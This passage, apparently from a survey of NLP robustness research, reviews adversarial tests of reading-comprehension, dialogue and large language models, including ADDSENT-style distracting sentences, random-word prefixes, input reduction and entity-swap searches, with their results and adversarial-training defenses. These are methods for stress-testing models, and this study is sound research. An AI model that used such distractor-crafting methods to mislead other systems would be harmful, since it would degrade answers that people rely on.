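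This is a large improvement, but all the distracting sentences in the tests came from ADDSENT or close variants of it. Wang and Bansal found that the model still had trouble with antonyms. Marking which words in the paragraph and question were synonyms or antonyms of each other raised its ADDSENT score by another two points, to 78.9.

### Oversensitivity or overstability?

The whole input is x = (p, q) before the edit and x′ = (p + s, q) after it. Jia and Liang accept only sentences that leave the correct answer unchanged, so o(x) = o(x′). The model fails when it switches from the correct answer to another, so f(x) ≠ f(x′). This is oversensitivity, which is presumably why Welbl and colleagues group this attack with the meaning-preserving ones.

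Jia and Liang use "overstability" to describe how a model treats the added sentence. "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution" would answer the question, but it no longer does when "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". A model that answers "Central Park" based on the altered sentence has failed to respond to a change that matters. Jia compares such sentences to minimal pairs, which in linguistics are two expressions that differ in a single detail, and still calls the weakness overstability, as do Wang and Bansal.

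Both descriptions can fit the same wrong answer, because the type of error depends on the starting input. A direct test for overstability could start with a paragraph in which only the ABC sentence answers the question, so that "Central Park" is correct. After the change to "NBC" and "foreign", the question would have no answer, and a model that still chose "Central Park" would be overstable. Jia and Liang measured oversensitivity and offered overstability as the explanation, but they did not test such pairs, and every question in the SQuAD of 2017 had an answer in its paragraph.

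The explanation fits ADDSENT well. The models nearly always took their wrong answers from the added sentence, as one would expect if they mistook it for an answer. Word overlap also seems to have mattered. Of the questions that BiDAF Ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The models also failed less often on short questions. Jia and Liang think this is because ADDSENT always changes at least one word, which leaves a short question with few words in common with the distracting sentence.

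Training against overstability provides more evidence. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT to return "no answer" when a swapped name made the question unanswerable from the paragraph. Its F1 score then rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on ADDSENT and from 74.9 to 76.5 on ADDONESENT, although the training had included no distracting sentences. A model that is more sensitive to names should be harder to fool with "NBC". But the gains are small, so overstability can't fully explain why distracting sentences fool models.

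ADDANY fits much less well. "Tesla move move other george" is not a slightly altered version of a sentence that answers the question. The search starts from random words and never makes a meaning-changing edit. The comparison in Jia and Liang's table would have to be stretched a long way to cover ADDANY, by arguing that the model overlooks the difference between a sentence and a jumble containing the same words, much as the essay scorers overlooked shuffled sentences. That argument doesn't work for ADDCOMMON, which takes no words from the question and still lowered the four models' scores by almost 30 points.

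The gibberish in ADDANY and ADDCOMMON also seems to exploit quirks of particular models, so "oversensitivity" is the better name for these failures. Word strings chosen to fool BiDAF Ensemble reduced its score to 2.7, but the single version of Match-LSTM still scored 48.8 on them. ADDSENT sentences chosen to fool BiDAF Ensemble reduced the same Match-LSTM model's score to 32.7, close to the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen to fool Match-LSTM itself.

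The choice between "overstability" and "oversensitivity" affects what counts as a repair. Retraining BiDAF removed most of the oversensitivity that ADDSENT measures, but the model had apparently not learned to tell a sentence about NBC from one about ABC. Jia and Liang suggest a test that would fit their term, "overstability", exactly. The test would involve making meaning-changing edits to texts for machine translation and looking for edits that leave the translation unchanged.

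### Irrelevant text and newer language models

Researchers still use added text to test the large language models that have replaced systems like BiDAF. Of these tests, *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) most resembles ADDSENT. It uses questions that require several pieces of information and adds whole paragraphs that seem to lead to another answer. Adding four such paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points.

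In January 2026, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared different kinds of irrelevant text on eleven datasets, which cover document search, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a distractor that another language model had written to resemble the question. The average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell as follows:

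| Added text | Average score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | |
| Random document | 70.8 | 9.0% |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 19.6% |
| Text resembling the question | 48.0 | 38.3% |

Text resembling the question lowered the average score of all seven models tested the most. This agrees with Jia and Liang's explanation, since a distractor that looks like an answer is easier to mistake for one. But the size of the drop varied widely between tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one test of questions about several documents and only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues average the scores using the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest ones.

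This kind of edit can also cause errors on mathematical problems. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces a school problem from 2023 in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. A language model correctly worked out Jessica's age but failed when the problem also mentioned how old Claire's father had been twenty years earlier.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran a similar test at graduate level in August 2026. He wrote 60 microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, that did not change the correct answer. Across 38 language models and more than 45,000 responses, the passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven models did worse, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by a negligible 0.2 points.

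Models that reason step by step before answering lost as much accuracy from the irrelevant passage as models that cannot. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy with and without the passage, but did not detectably shrink the gap. The models also tended to rate the problems with the passage as easier, although they got more of them wrong.

A modern counterpart to ADDANY had a smaller average effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of invented words in front of test questions in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026). They drew the words at random, whereas ADDANY searched for the most harmful ones. They ran the models with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be switched off, and asked each question 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without.

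On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by only 2.1 points overall, but by an average of 26.2 points on the tenth of the questions with the largest losses, after a correction for chance variation. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but its accuracy on the worst tenth still fell by 10.0 points. The averages barely moved because other questions became easier for the models. If oversensitivity requires the original answer to be right, only the losses count. Zhang and colleagues found no set of questions that was fragile for every model. On average, a question's change in accuracy on one model was uncorrelated with its change on another.

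Invented words cannot pass for an answer, so mistaking them for one is an unlikely cause here. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for another cause in November 2026 by examining the internal workings of five small open models. They gave the models the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured how various additions changed the internal score for "Berlin":

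| Sentence placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helped, even though it has the same form as an ADDSENT distractor, with another country and another answer. Kukreja and colleagues explain that it works as a demonstration of the task. A sentence that resembles the question is therefore not always harmful, at least when a model only has to complete a sentence rather than find the answer in a paragraph.

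The sentence about computers is harder to explain, because it offers no other capital. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of its effect to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence. They then passed on less of the information in the question that favours "Berlin", which accounted for most of the drop in their support for the right answer. The heads that pick out a capital largely ignored the computers. The model was therefore oversensitive without the confusion that Jia and Liang had in mind. When the researchers blocked about ten heads in each model from attending to the added text, the models recovered 57% of their lost accuracy on average across four tasks, and helpful additions kept most of their benefit.

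## Testing dialogue systems for both errors, 2018

In 2018, Niu and Bansal tested for both errors in dialogue systems, which read a conversation and write the next message. They looked for oversensitivity with edits that should not change the reply. They looked for overstability with edits that should change it, a kind of test Jia and Liang had not run the year before. Niu and Bansal then trained the systems to avoid each error.

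Such tests are harder to score for dialogue than for SQuAD, where each question has one correct answer. Many replies can suit the same message, and a reply can still be suitable after the message changes.

### Two tasks and three models

Most of the tests used technical support conversations about Ubuntu, an operating system. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015) describes how these conversations were extracted from public chat rooms, where many people write at once. People there usually start a message with the name of the person they are addressing, so a program can pick out conversations between two people.

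Niu and Bansal tried two models on this task. *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first, VHRED. One network turns each message into a list of numbers, another combines these lists in order, and a third writes the reply word by word. Before writing, VHRED draws a random value meant to set broad features of the reply, such as its topic.

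The other model, Reranking-RL, learned through rewards to avoid dull replies. After the model wrote a reply G, Niu and Bansal gave it an unrelated conversation S_R and used −log P(G | S_R) as the reward. A reply like "ok" is likely after almost any conversation, so it received a low reward.

The second task, CoCoA, is a game that He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) designed in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. Two players each have a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school and employer, and exactly one friend is on both lists. A player can send a message, such as "do you have anyone who went to columbia?", or select a friend. The other player sees every selection, and both may guess again after a wrong one. They win when both have selected the shared friend.

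Niu and Bansal had two copies of a bot called DynoNet play this game together. DynoNet stores the friends and their details as a network of linked items, and updates an item when a message mentions it.

### The edits

Niu and Bansal made five Should-Not-Change edits and two Should-Change edits to the Ubuntu conversations:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Should not change the reply** | | |
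| Swap neighbouring words | "I don't want you to go" | "I don't want to you go" |
| Drop very common words | "Ben ate the carrot" | "Ben ate carrot" |
| Replace words from a paraphrase database | "She bought a bike" | "She purchased a bicycle" |
| Generate a paraphrase | "How old are you" | "What's your age" |
| Add grammar errors | "He doesn't like cakes" | "He don't like cake" |
| **Should change the reply** | | |
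| Add a negation | "I want some coffee" | "I don't want some coffee" |
| Insert an antonym | "You need to install Ubuntu" | "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" |

Niu and Bansal created the grammar errors by reversing corrections that editors had made to 9,919 journal articles. They generated paraphrases with a neural network trained on five million pairs of sentences. When dropping common words, they kept "not" and question words such as "who", because losing them would often confuse the meaning.

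The CoCoA tests used three more Should-Change edits. The first replaced every word of the bots' messages with random words. The second replaced every word except the entities, meaning the names, schools, employers and other details from the lists. The third replaced only the entities, with misleading ones. For example, it could replace a bot's mention of Google with another employer that was on the partner's list but did not belong to the shared friend.

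Unlike ADDSENT, these methods do not search for the edit that most reduces a particular model's performance. The results therefore reflect typical edits rather than the worst ones an attacker could find.

### Why the scores read in opposite directions

Niu and Bansal scored the Ubuntu replies with two measures from *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Serban, Klinger and colleagues, 2016). Activity F1 compares the verbs in the model's reply with those in the reply a person wrote, counting only 192 listed verbs, such as "install" and "download". Entity F1 does the same for 3,115 technical terms.

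F1 compares the model's reply with a human reply, which stays the same when the conversation is edited. The human reply should still fit after a harmless edit, so a drop in F1 suggests oversensitivity. It should no longer fit after an edit that changes the meaning, so a good model's F1 should drop, and an unchanged F1 suggests overstability. The usual scoring of image attacks also keeps the original label, but it counts an unchanged answer as a success regardless of the edit's effect.

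Before any training on edited conversations, the activity F1 scores were:

| Input | VHRED | Reranking-RL | A good model's score would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.94 | 5.67 | |
| Swapped words | 6.10 | 5.49 | stay |
| Dropped words | 5.49 | 5.51 | stay |
| Replaced words | 5.38 | 5.28 | stay |
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25 | 4.47 | stay |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.33 | stay |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.61 | fall |
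| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.68 | fall |

Neither model's score changed significantly after negation or antonyms. Niu and Bansal conclude that both models ignored these changes in meaning.

The largest drop, after generated paraphrases, is probably not all oversensitivity. People rated how well these paraphrases matched the originals at 3.26 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.54 for pairs from the paraphrasing network's training data. One paraphrase shortened "download latest compat-wireless and compile" to "download latest and compile", which loses the name of the software, so a worse reply to it is little evidence of oversensitivity. The drops after replaced words and grammar errors are smaller but easier to interpret.

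The Should-Change edits can also fail. In one conversation, the antonym program turned "depends on" into "depends off", which is ungrammatical and doesn't give the message a new meaning. Niu and Bansal did not ask people whether the negated and reversed messages needed different replies.

### What an unchanged F1 can hide

F1 runs from 0 to 100, so a score near 6 is very low. It was low even at the time, since Serban and colleagues, who devised the measure, had already reached an activity F1 of 11.43 with another model. Scores are low partly because the measure compares each model reply with only one human reply. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The human reply turns the idea down, while the model's reply welcomes it. Both are reasonable, but they share no words.

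The average is near 6, so most replies probably share no listed verb with the human reply. Such a reply can change completely and still score zero. An edit can also remove some matches and create others, as Tran found with answers to test questions, and leave the average unchanged.

Niu and Bansal's own figures show that the replies did change. They represented each text by the average of its word embeddings and compared the averages, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction:

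| Edit | Similarity of conversations (VHRED) | Similarity of replies (VHRED) | Similarity of replies (Reranking-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Replaced words | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Negation | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Antonyms | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

After the negation, the similarity between VHRED's old and new replies was 0.69, close to the 0.71 after a harmless swap of neighbouring words. Identical replies would have scored 1.00, so VHRED did change its replies, even though F1 stayed the same. The fault seems to be that it changed them about as much when the edit mattered as when it did not.

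The comparison with replaced words supports Niu and Bansal's view better than the F1 scores do. Replacing words and adding negations altered the conversations equally by this measure, yet the harmless replacements changed both models' replies more.

The measure is crude, though. It ignores word order, so swapping words leaves the conversations at 1.00, and adding a single "not" barely changes the average for a long message. When Liu and colleagues used it to compare model replies with human ones on Ubuntu conversations, the scores had no significant correlation with people's ratings (−0.14). There is also no figure for the similarity between two replies to the same conversation. In Serban and colleagues' design, VHRED draws a new random value for each reply, so some of the variation may not come from the edits.

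### DynoNet and random words

DynoNet's results look more dramatic:

| Messages between the bots | Games completed | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 | 16.06 |
| All words random | 0.82 | 22.87 |
| Words random, entities kept | 0.95 | 17.19 |
| Misleading entities | 0.77 | 24.11 |

With random words around the right entities, the bots finished as many games as before but needed about one more turn. Niu and Bansal conclude that the bots used only the entities in each other's messages. If so, DynoNet could not distinguish "most of my friends work for Google" from "none of my friends work for Google". Niu and Bansal report no results for negation or antonyms here, reasoning that these could hardly affect a model that still works with random words.

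The completion rate of 0.82 with completely random messages is less surprising given that every selection shows the other bot a full entry from the list, and no list has more than 12 entries. Two bots that keep selecting will often find the shared friend without any conversation. Pairs of people also had a completion rate of 0.82 in a test by He and colleagues, who observe that games usually failed because someone left the chat early. The completion rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the players understood each other.

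It is also doubtful whether this counts as overstability. Random words do not change which friend is on both lists, so a bot that still finds that friend has made no mistake. A test for overstability would have to look at the bot's next message instead. Niu and Bansal explain that they did not retrain DynoNet because the original reply becomes almost impossible after random words, even when the entities stay. They give no figures, but if they are right, the other words influence what DynoNet writes next, though they hardly affect the outcome of the game.

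In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained other models on the same game and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next message a person wrote. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) had a perplexity of 10.63 on normal conversations. Shuffling the words within every message raised it by only 0.07, while deleting all nouns raised it by 1.50. For an older type of network with attention, the increases were 2.35 and 3.28 respectively. This supports the idea that such models rely more on nouns than on word order, though the transformer was much less sensitive to word order than the older network.

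### Training a model to drop its old reply

Niu and Bansal used ordinary adversarial training for the harmless edits, with the original reply as the label. That label would be wrong after a Should-Change edit, because a model trained to answer "I don't want some coffee" with "Sure, I will bring you some coffee" would learn to ignore "don't".

Niu and Bansal had no new replies to train on, so they used the old reply as an example of what *not* to say, through a max-margin loss:

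L_MM = max(0, M + log P(t|a) − log P(t|s))

Here t is the original reply, s the normal input and a the altered one. The loss is zero once the original reply is sufficiently less likely after the altered input than after the normal one. The margin M, which they set to 0.1, determines how much less likely it must be. They added this loss, with equal weight, to the ordinary loss on normal conversations so that the model would not forget how to reply to those.

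Suppose the coffee reply has a probability of 0.020 after "I want some coffee". With invented probabilities for the negated request and natural logarithms, the loss would be:

| P(t\|s) | P(t\|a) | log P(t\|a) − log P(t\|s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.020 | 0.019 | −0.051 | 0.049 |
| 0.020 | 0.018 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.693 | 0 |

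The second row shows a model that ignores the negation entirely. Training lowers P(t|a) to about 0.018, after which the loss has no further effect. This is a weak target, because a reply that has become 10% less likely may still be the model's most likely reply. The loss also does not specify what the model should say instead.

In practice, Niu and Bansal had to change the formula. After ordinary training, their models already gave the human reply a lower probability when the input was altered, so the loss had little to correct. They replaced t with the model's own current reply, which kept changing during training. The lower probability is somewhat at odds with the claim that the models ignored negation, though Niu and Bansal do not say how large the drop was.

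### After the training

The table below gives VHRED's activity F1 after training on each kind of edit. The last column shows how people judged each trained model's replies against the original model's, using 100 samples per trained model.

| Edits used in training | F1 on edited input | F1 on normal input (5.94 before) | Trained model won / tied / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 6.47 | 6.42 | 49 / 19 / 32 |
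| Dropped words | 6.23 | 6.29 | 45 / 19 / 36 |
| Replaced words | 6.39 | 6.32 | 37 / 22 / 41 |
| Generated paraphrases | 5.89 | 6.11 | 41 / 26 / 33 |
| Grammar errors | 5.93 | 6.05 | 41 / 29 / 30 |
| All five of the above | not reported | 6.74 | 49 / 22 / 28 |
| Negation | 5.01 | 6.07 | 34 / 25 / 41 |
| Antonyms | 5.43 | 5.98 | 40 / 29 / 31 |

Training on harmless edits raised scores on edited conversations, and mostly on normal ones too. Niu and Bansal also dealt with grammar errors without edited training data by splitting words into smaller pieces, so that "cakes" becomes "cake" and "s" and still resembles "cake". Grammar errors then lowered VHRED's activity F1 only from 5.99 to 5.86, which was not a significant drop.

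The max-margin loss lowered scores on the negated conversations, as intended. VHRED's activity F1 fell from 6.06 to 5.01, and Reranking-RL's from 5.61 to 4.92. Antonym training had a weaker effect, and VHRED's entity F1 on the antonym conversations barely changed (3.56 to 3.43). Performance on normal conversations did not drop, and Reranking-RL's activity F1 rose to 6.10 after training on negation. Niu and Bansal saw no significant change when they used the same loss with random conversations instead of the altered ones, so the loss alone does not explain that gain.

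The human comparisons are less favourable. People preferred the original VHRED to the one trained on negation by 41% to 34%, and to the one trained on replaced words by 41% to 37%. With 100 samples, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The 49% to 28% result for the five harmless edits combined is harder to attribute to chance. The judges were online workers who usually knew little about Ubuntu, which is why Serban and colleagues had decided against such a study of VHRED's Ubuntu replies. Niu and Bansal knew of the problem and used the judges to assess naturalness and F1 to assess technical content.

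The judges compared only replies to normal conversations, so nobody rated the new replies to negated ones. A lower F1 doesn't show that those replies were good, because a useless reply can lower it as much as a correct one. In one example, a message that recommended reinstalling a program became "suggest you don't reinstall grub". The original VHRED gave the same reply to both versions, as an overstable model would. After training, it answered the altered version by saying twice that it didn't know how to do that. The published antonym example for VHRED also ends in "I don't know". Reranking-RL did better in one case, where its suggestion for mounting a drive became "then it's not mounted". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the training produced empty replies. Niu and Bansal released the altered test conversations and the trained VHRED models, so someone else could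 count the empty replies.

Later work has avoided the problem by establishing the correct answer after each edit. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had four people label each altered text for four classification tasks, including detecting contradictions in dialogue, without seeing the original label. A model that keeps its old answer after a real change in meaning can then be marked wrong directly, without inferring the error from a score that failed to drop. Across all six tasks and models from BERT to GPT-5, fluent edits generally did more damage than misspellings and similar noise, and negation was especially harmful. However, their main score counts every switch between a right and a wrong answer, so it does not separate overstability from oversensitivity.

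## Questions altered or cut down while the answer stays the same, 2018–2020

Niu and Bansal had inferred overstability from scores that did not drop. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers tested for it more directly by changing a question and checking whether the model repeated its old answer. At first they deleted words, which often left fragments that nobody could answer. Later they wrote complete new questions, by computer or by hand, so that people could identify the right answer.

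### Deleting words until the answer changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, wanted to find the words on which a model's answer depends. They measured the importance of a word xᵢ by how much the model's confidence in its answer y falls without it:

importance of xᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ is the input with that word removed. Their method, input reduction, works as follows:

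1. The model answers the full question.
2. A program estimates the importance of every word.
3. It deletes the least important one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for as long as the model gives the same answer.

To find even shorter versions, Feng and colleagues also used beam search, in which the program follows up to five partly shortened versions at once. They tried the program on SQuAD questions, on questions about images, and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The program shortened only the questions and, in SNLI, the second sentences.

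The words left in the question were often not the ones that mattered. In one SQuAD paragraph, Tesla uses Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After the program cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

After cutting, the questions about paragraphs and images averaged 2.3 words, and the SNLI sentences averaged 1.5. For comparison, in tests by Welbl and colleagues, questions from a later version of SQuAD averaged between 11 and 12 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word.

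Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had got right and showed the full versions to one group of online workers and the shortened ones to another:

| Task | People's score on full inputs | People's score on shortened inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
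| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The model's accuracy was the same on both versions because the program stops before the answer changes. Human accuracy generally fell sharply, with a partial exception for the SNLI contradictions. People still recognised 60.6% of them, so those fragments probably kept some useful information.

Removing one word can make a question unanswerable without changing the model's answer. In one example, a passage names the places where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised for the Super Bowl. The program first removed "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question no longer specified a team, but the model kept choosing the Broncos' practice ground, with a confidence of about 0.9 until only a few words were left.

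Feng and colleagues attribute the result partly to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability but does not train it to lower its confidence when an input has no answer. They compare the fragments to the images of random noise that Goodfellow and colleagues' network classified as digits with high confidence. They also attribute the result to a kind of sensitivity, in which deleting one unimportant word can completely change which of the remaining words seem important. In one question, "advertisement" went from most to least important in a single step. This is not oversensitivity as defined above, because the model's answer stays the same.

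As a remedy, they trained the models further to be unsure about fragments, by maximising

Σ log P(y | x) + λ Σ H(P(y | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary examples and the second covers shortened ones, x̃. The entropy H is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all answers, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. After training, the program could shorten SQuAD questions only to 5.0 words on average. A question that had been shortened to "did" now became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and people's F1 score on the shortened questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The model did not get worse at ordinary questions. The improvement was smaller on the other two tasks, where the average length rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words for SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 for questions about images.

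### What is the right answer to "did"?

Welbl and colleagues cite input reduction as earlier evidence of undersensitivity, their word for overstability. It fits the term only loosely, because the model keeps its answer when the question loses its meaning, whereas overstability requires the edit to change the correct answer. Welbl and colleagues themselves object that it is unclear how a model should respond to such unnatural text. Tramèr and colleagues would put the reduced question "did" in their garbage class and not count it as overstability.

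SQuAD at that time also had no "no answer" option. A model had to pick some words from the paragraph, so its old answer was as good a choice as any. Feng and colleagues mainly criticise the model's high confidence, which is easier to fault.

Some SNLI fragments come closer to overstability. In one pair, the first sentence says that a man and a woman are dancing in the street, and the second says that two men are. The model correctly predicted a contradiction. It still predicted one, with a confidence of 0.71, when the second sentence was cut to the word "dancing", even though that word is consistent with the first sentence.

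Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested the same type of image model but replaced words as well as deleting them. The model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how *spherical* they were. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood", the model repeated 75.6% of its correct answers. Many of these questions are nonsense too, so the objection to fragments still partly applies.

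They also ran an "overstability test", in which they deleted every word from the questions that was not on a short list. The model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all, by guessing from the image, so keeping more than half with only the word "color" on the list is less of a failure than it sounds.

The same model was also oversensitive to harmless additions. Putting "in not a lot of words" in front of each question reduced its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Mudrakarta and colleagues tried three such phrases, and the model answered only 19% of the questions correctly no matter which one was added. They built the phrases from words the model weighted too heavily, such as "what" and "many". The model made both errors because it ignored important words and relied on unimportant ones.

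### Searching for complete questions

Welbl and colleagues avoided fragments by looking for complete alternative questions. They used SQuAD2.0, a 2018 version of SQuAD with more than 43,000 unanswerable questions, and a BERT model trained to reply "no answer" to them. One of its paragraphs tells how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. The model's answer to two questions about it was:

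| Question | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" | San Mateo | 0.98 |
| "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" | San Mateo | 0.99 |

An attack succeeds only if the model gives its old answer ŷ a *higher* probability after the edit:

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

This is stricter than the definition of overstability, which a model also meets if it repeats the answer with slightly less confidence.

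The program makes two kinds of swap. Part-of-speech swaps replace a word with another of the same grammatical type, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" Named-entity swaps replace a name with another of the same kind, such as "Italy" with "Las Vegas". The replacements come from Wikipedia paragraphs, which provide an average of 2,337 words for each grammatical type and 5,126 names for each kind of name.

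A beam search then chooses the swaps. In each round, it draws up to η random replacements, keeps the five altered questions that most raise the probability of the old answer, and continues from those. It stops at the first success or after ρ rounds, so it runs the model at most 5 · ρ · η times, or 7,680 times with six rounds and 256 replacements.

With a small search of one round and 32 replacements, part-of-speech swaps succeeded on more than 60% of the questions, and larger searches raised this to 95%. Named-entity swaps succeeded on 34% with the same small search and 54.7% with six rounds and 256 replacements. These figures exclude questions for which the model had already output "no answer".

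A model trained on SQuAD1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, failed on 70% with the small named-entity search, compared with 34% for the model trained on SQuAD2.0. Training on unanswerable questions therefore seems to help a lot, although the 70% is hard to interpret because the SQuAD1.1 model was never trained to decline a question.

Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each kind to see whether the swaps had worked as intended:

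| Effect of the swap | Part of speech | Named entity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: the old answer is now wrong | 51% | 84% | Asking when Tuvalu, not the United States, left the Bretton Woods Accord |
| The old answer is still right | 15% | 5% | "annual" fees → "every year" fees |
| The question makes no sense | 24% | 5% | "What year did the case go…" → "What scorer did the case go…" |
| The question is ungrammatical | 10% | 6% | "What would platform lower if there were fewer people?" |

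The 95% success rate for part-of-speech swaps therefore overstates how often they produced a valid attack. If the shares in the table hold for the largest searches, both kinds of swap produced a valid attack on a little under half of the questions (0.95 × 0.51 ≈ 0.48 and 0.547 × 0.84 ≈ 0.46). The true figures could be higher, because the program stopped at its first success and might have found a valid swap if it had continued.

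However, some valid attacks were on questions the model had already answered wrongly. The model's original answer was exactly right for only 56.4% of the questions that the program attacked successfully, compared with 73.0% of all questions. The other 43.6% would not count as overstability under the definition that requires a correct original answer.

The model was also less sure of its original answer to questions where the attack succeeded, giving it an average probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% where the attack failed. Questions with "what" were harder to attack than others. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to answer a question with a word like "where" just by finding a place, if the paragraph mentions only one, while it has to use more of a "what" question.

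RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but trained on more text, failed on 34.5% of the questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. BERT also failed on 90.7% of the questions that RoBERTa failed on, so the weakness was not limited to one model.

### Training a model to say "no answer"

Niu and Bansal had no correct reply to train on after a meaning-changing edit. With SQuAD2.0, a developer can simply label the altered questions "no answer", although a few of these labels will be wrong. Welbl and colleagues tried this with randomly chosen name swaps (data augmentation) and with swaps that a search had found to fool the current model (adversarial training):

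| Training | Successful attacks, η = 32 | Successful attacks, η = 256 | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random swaps | 4.5% | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With searched swaps | 11.0% | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Both methods greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. Random swaps worked better, perhaps because the model overfit to the searched swaps. The improvement also held for names not used in training. With 256 new names per step, attacks succeeded on 51.7% of the questions after ordinary training, 20.7% after training with random swaps and 23.8% after training with searched swaps.

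Training with random swaps left the model's overall F1 unchanged, but its F1 fell by almost five points on answerable questions and rose by almost five on unanswerable ones, as one would expect if it predicted "no answer" more often. Such a model could easily become oversensitive to rewordings, but Welbl and colleagues did not test for this. They did test one kind of harmless edit, Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Training with random swaps produced the small F1 gains on ADDSENT and ADDONESENT mentioned earlier, but the share of exactly correct answers on ADDONESENT rose by only 0.1 points.

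The largest benefit appeared when the ordinary training data invited a shortcut. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on paragraphs that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. The model could then learn to pick out the number without reading the rest of the question. At test time, the paragraphs contained several candidates:

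| Type of answer | F1 after biased training | With random swaps added | F1 after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The gain of 10.9 points for numbers is substantial, but it closes only a third of the gap to unbiased training.

### Contrast sets and revised reviews

People can write altered questions that make sense and have a known answer, though this takes more work. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset creators make small changes to their test examples that typically change the correct answer. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. For example, a sentence about two similarly coloured dogs in a photograph becomes false if "dogs" becomes "cats" or "two" becomes "three".

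Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets because they use the narrow definition from image research, which covers only oversensitivity. They also wrote their edits without using models, so that the edits would not target the quirks of one system.

They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, at one to three minutes per example for most of them. A model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and every altered version right. Some of the results were:

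| Dataset and task | Score on original test | Score on altered examples | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
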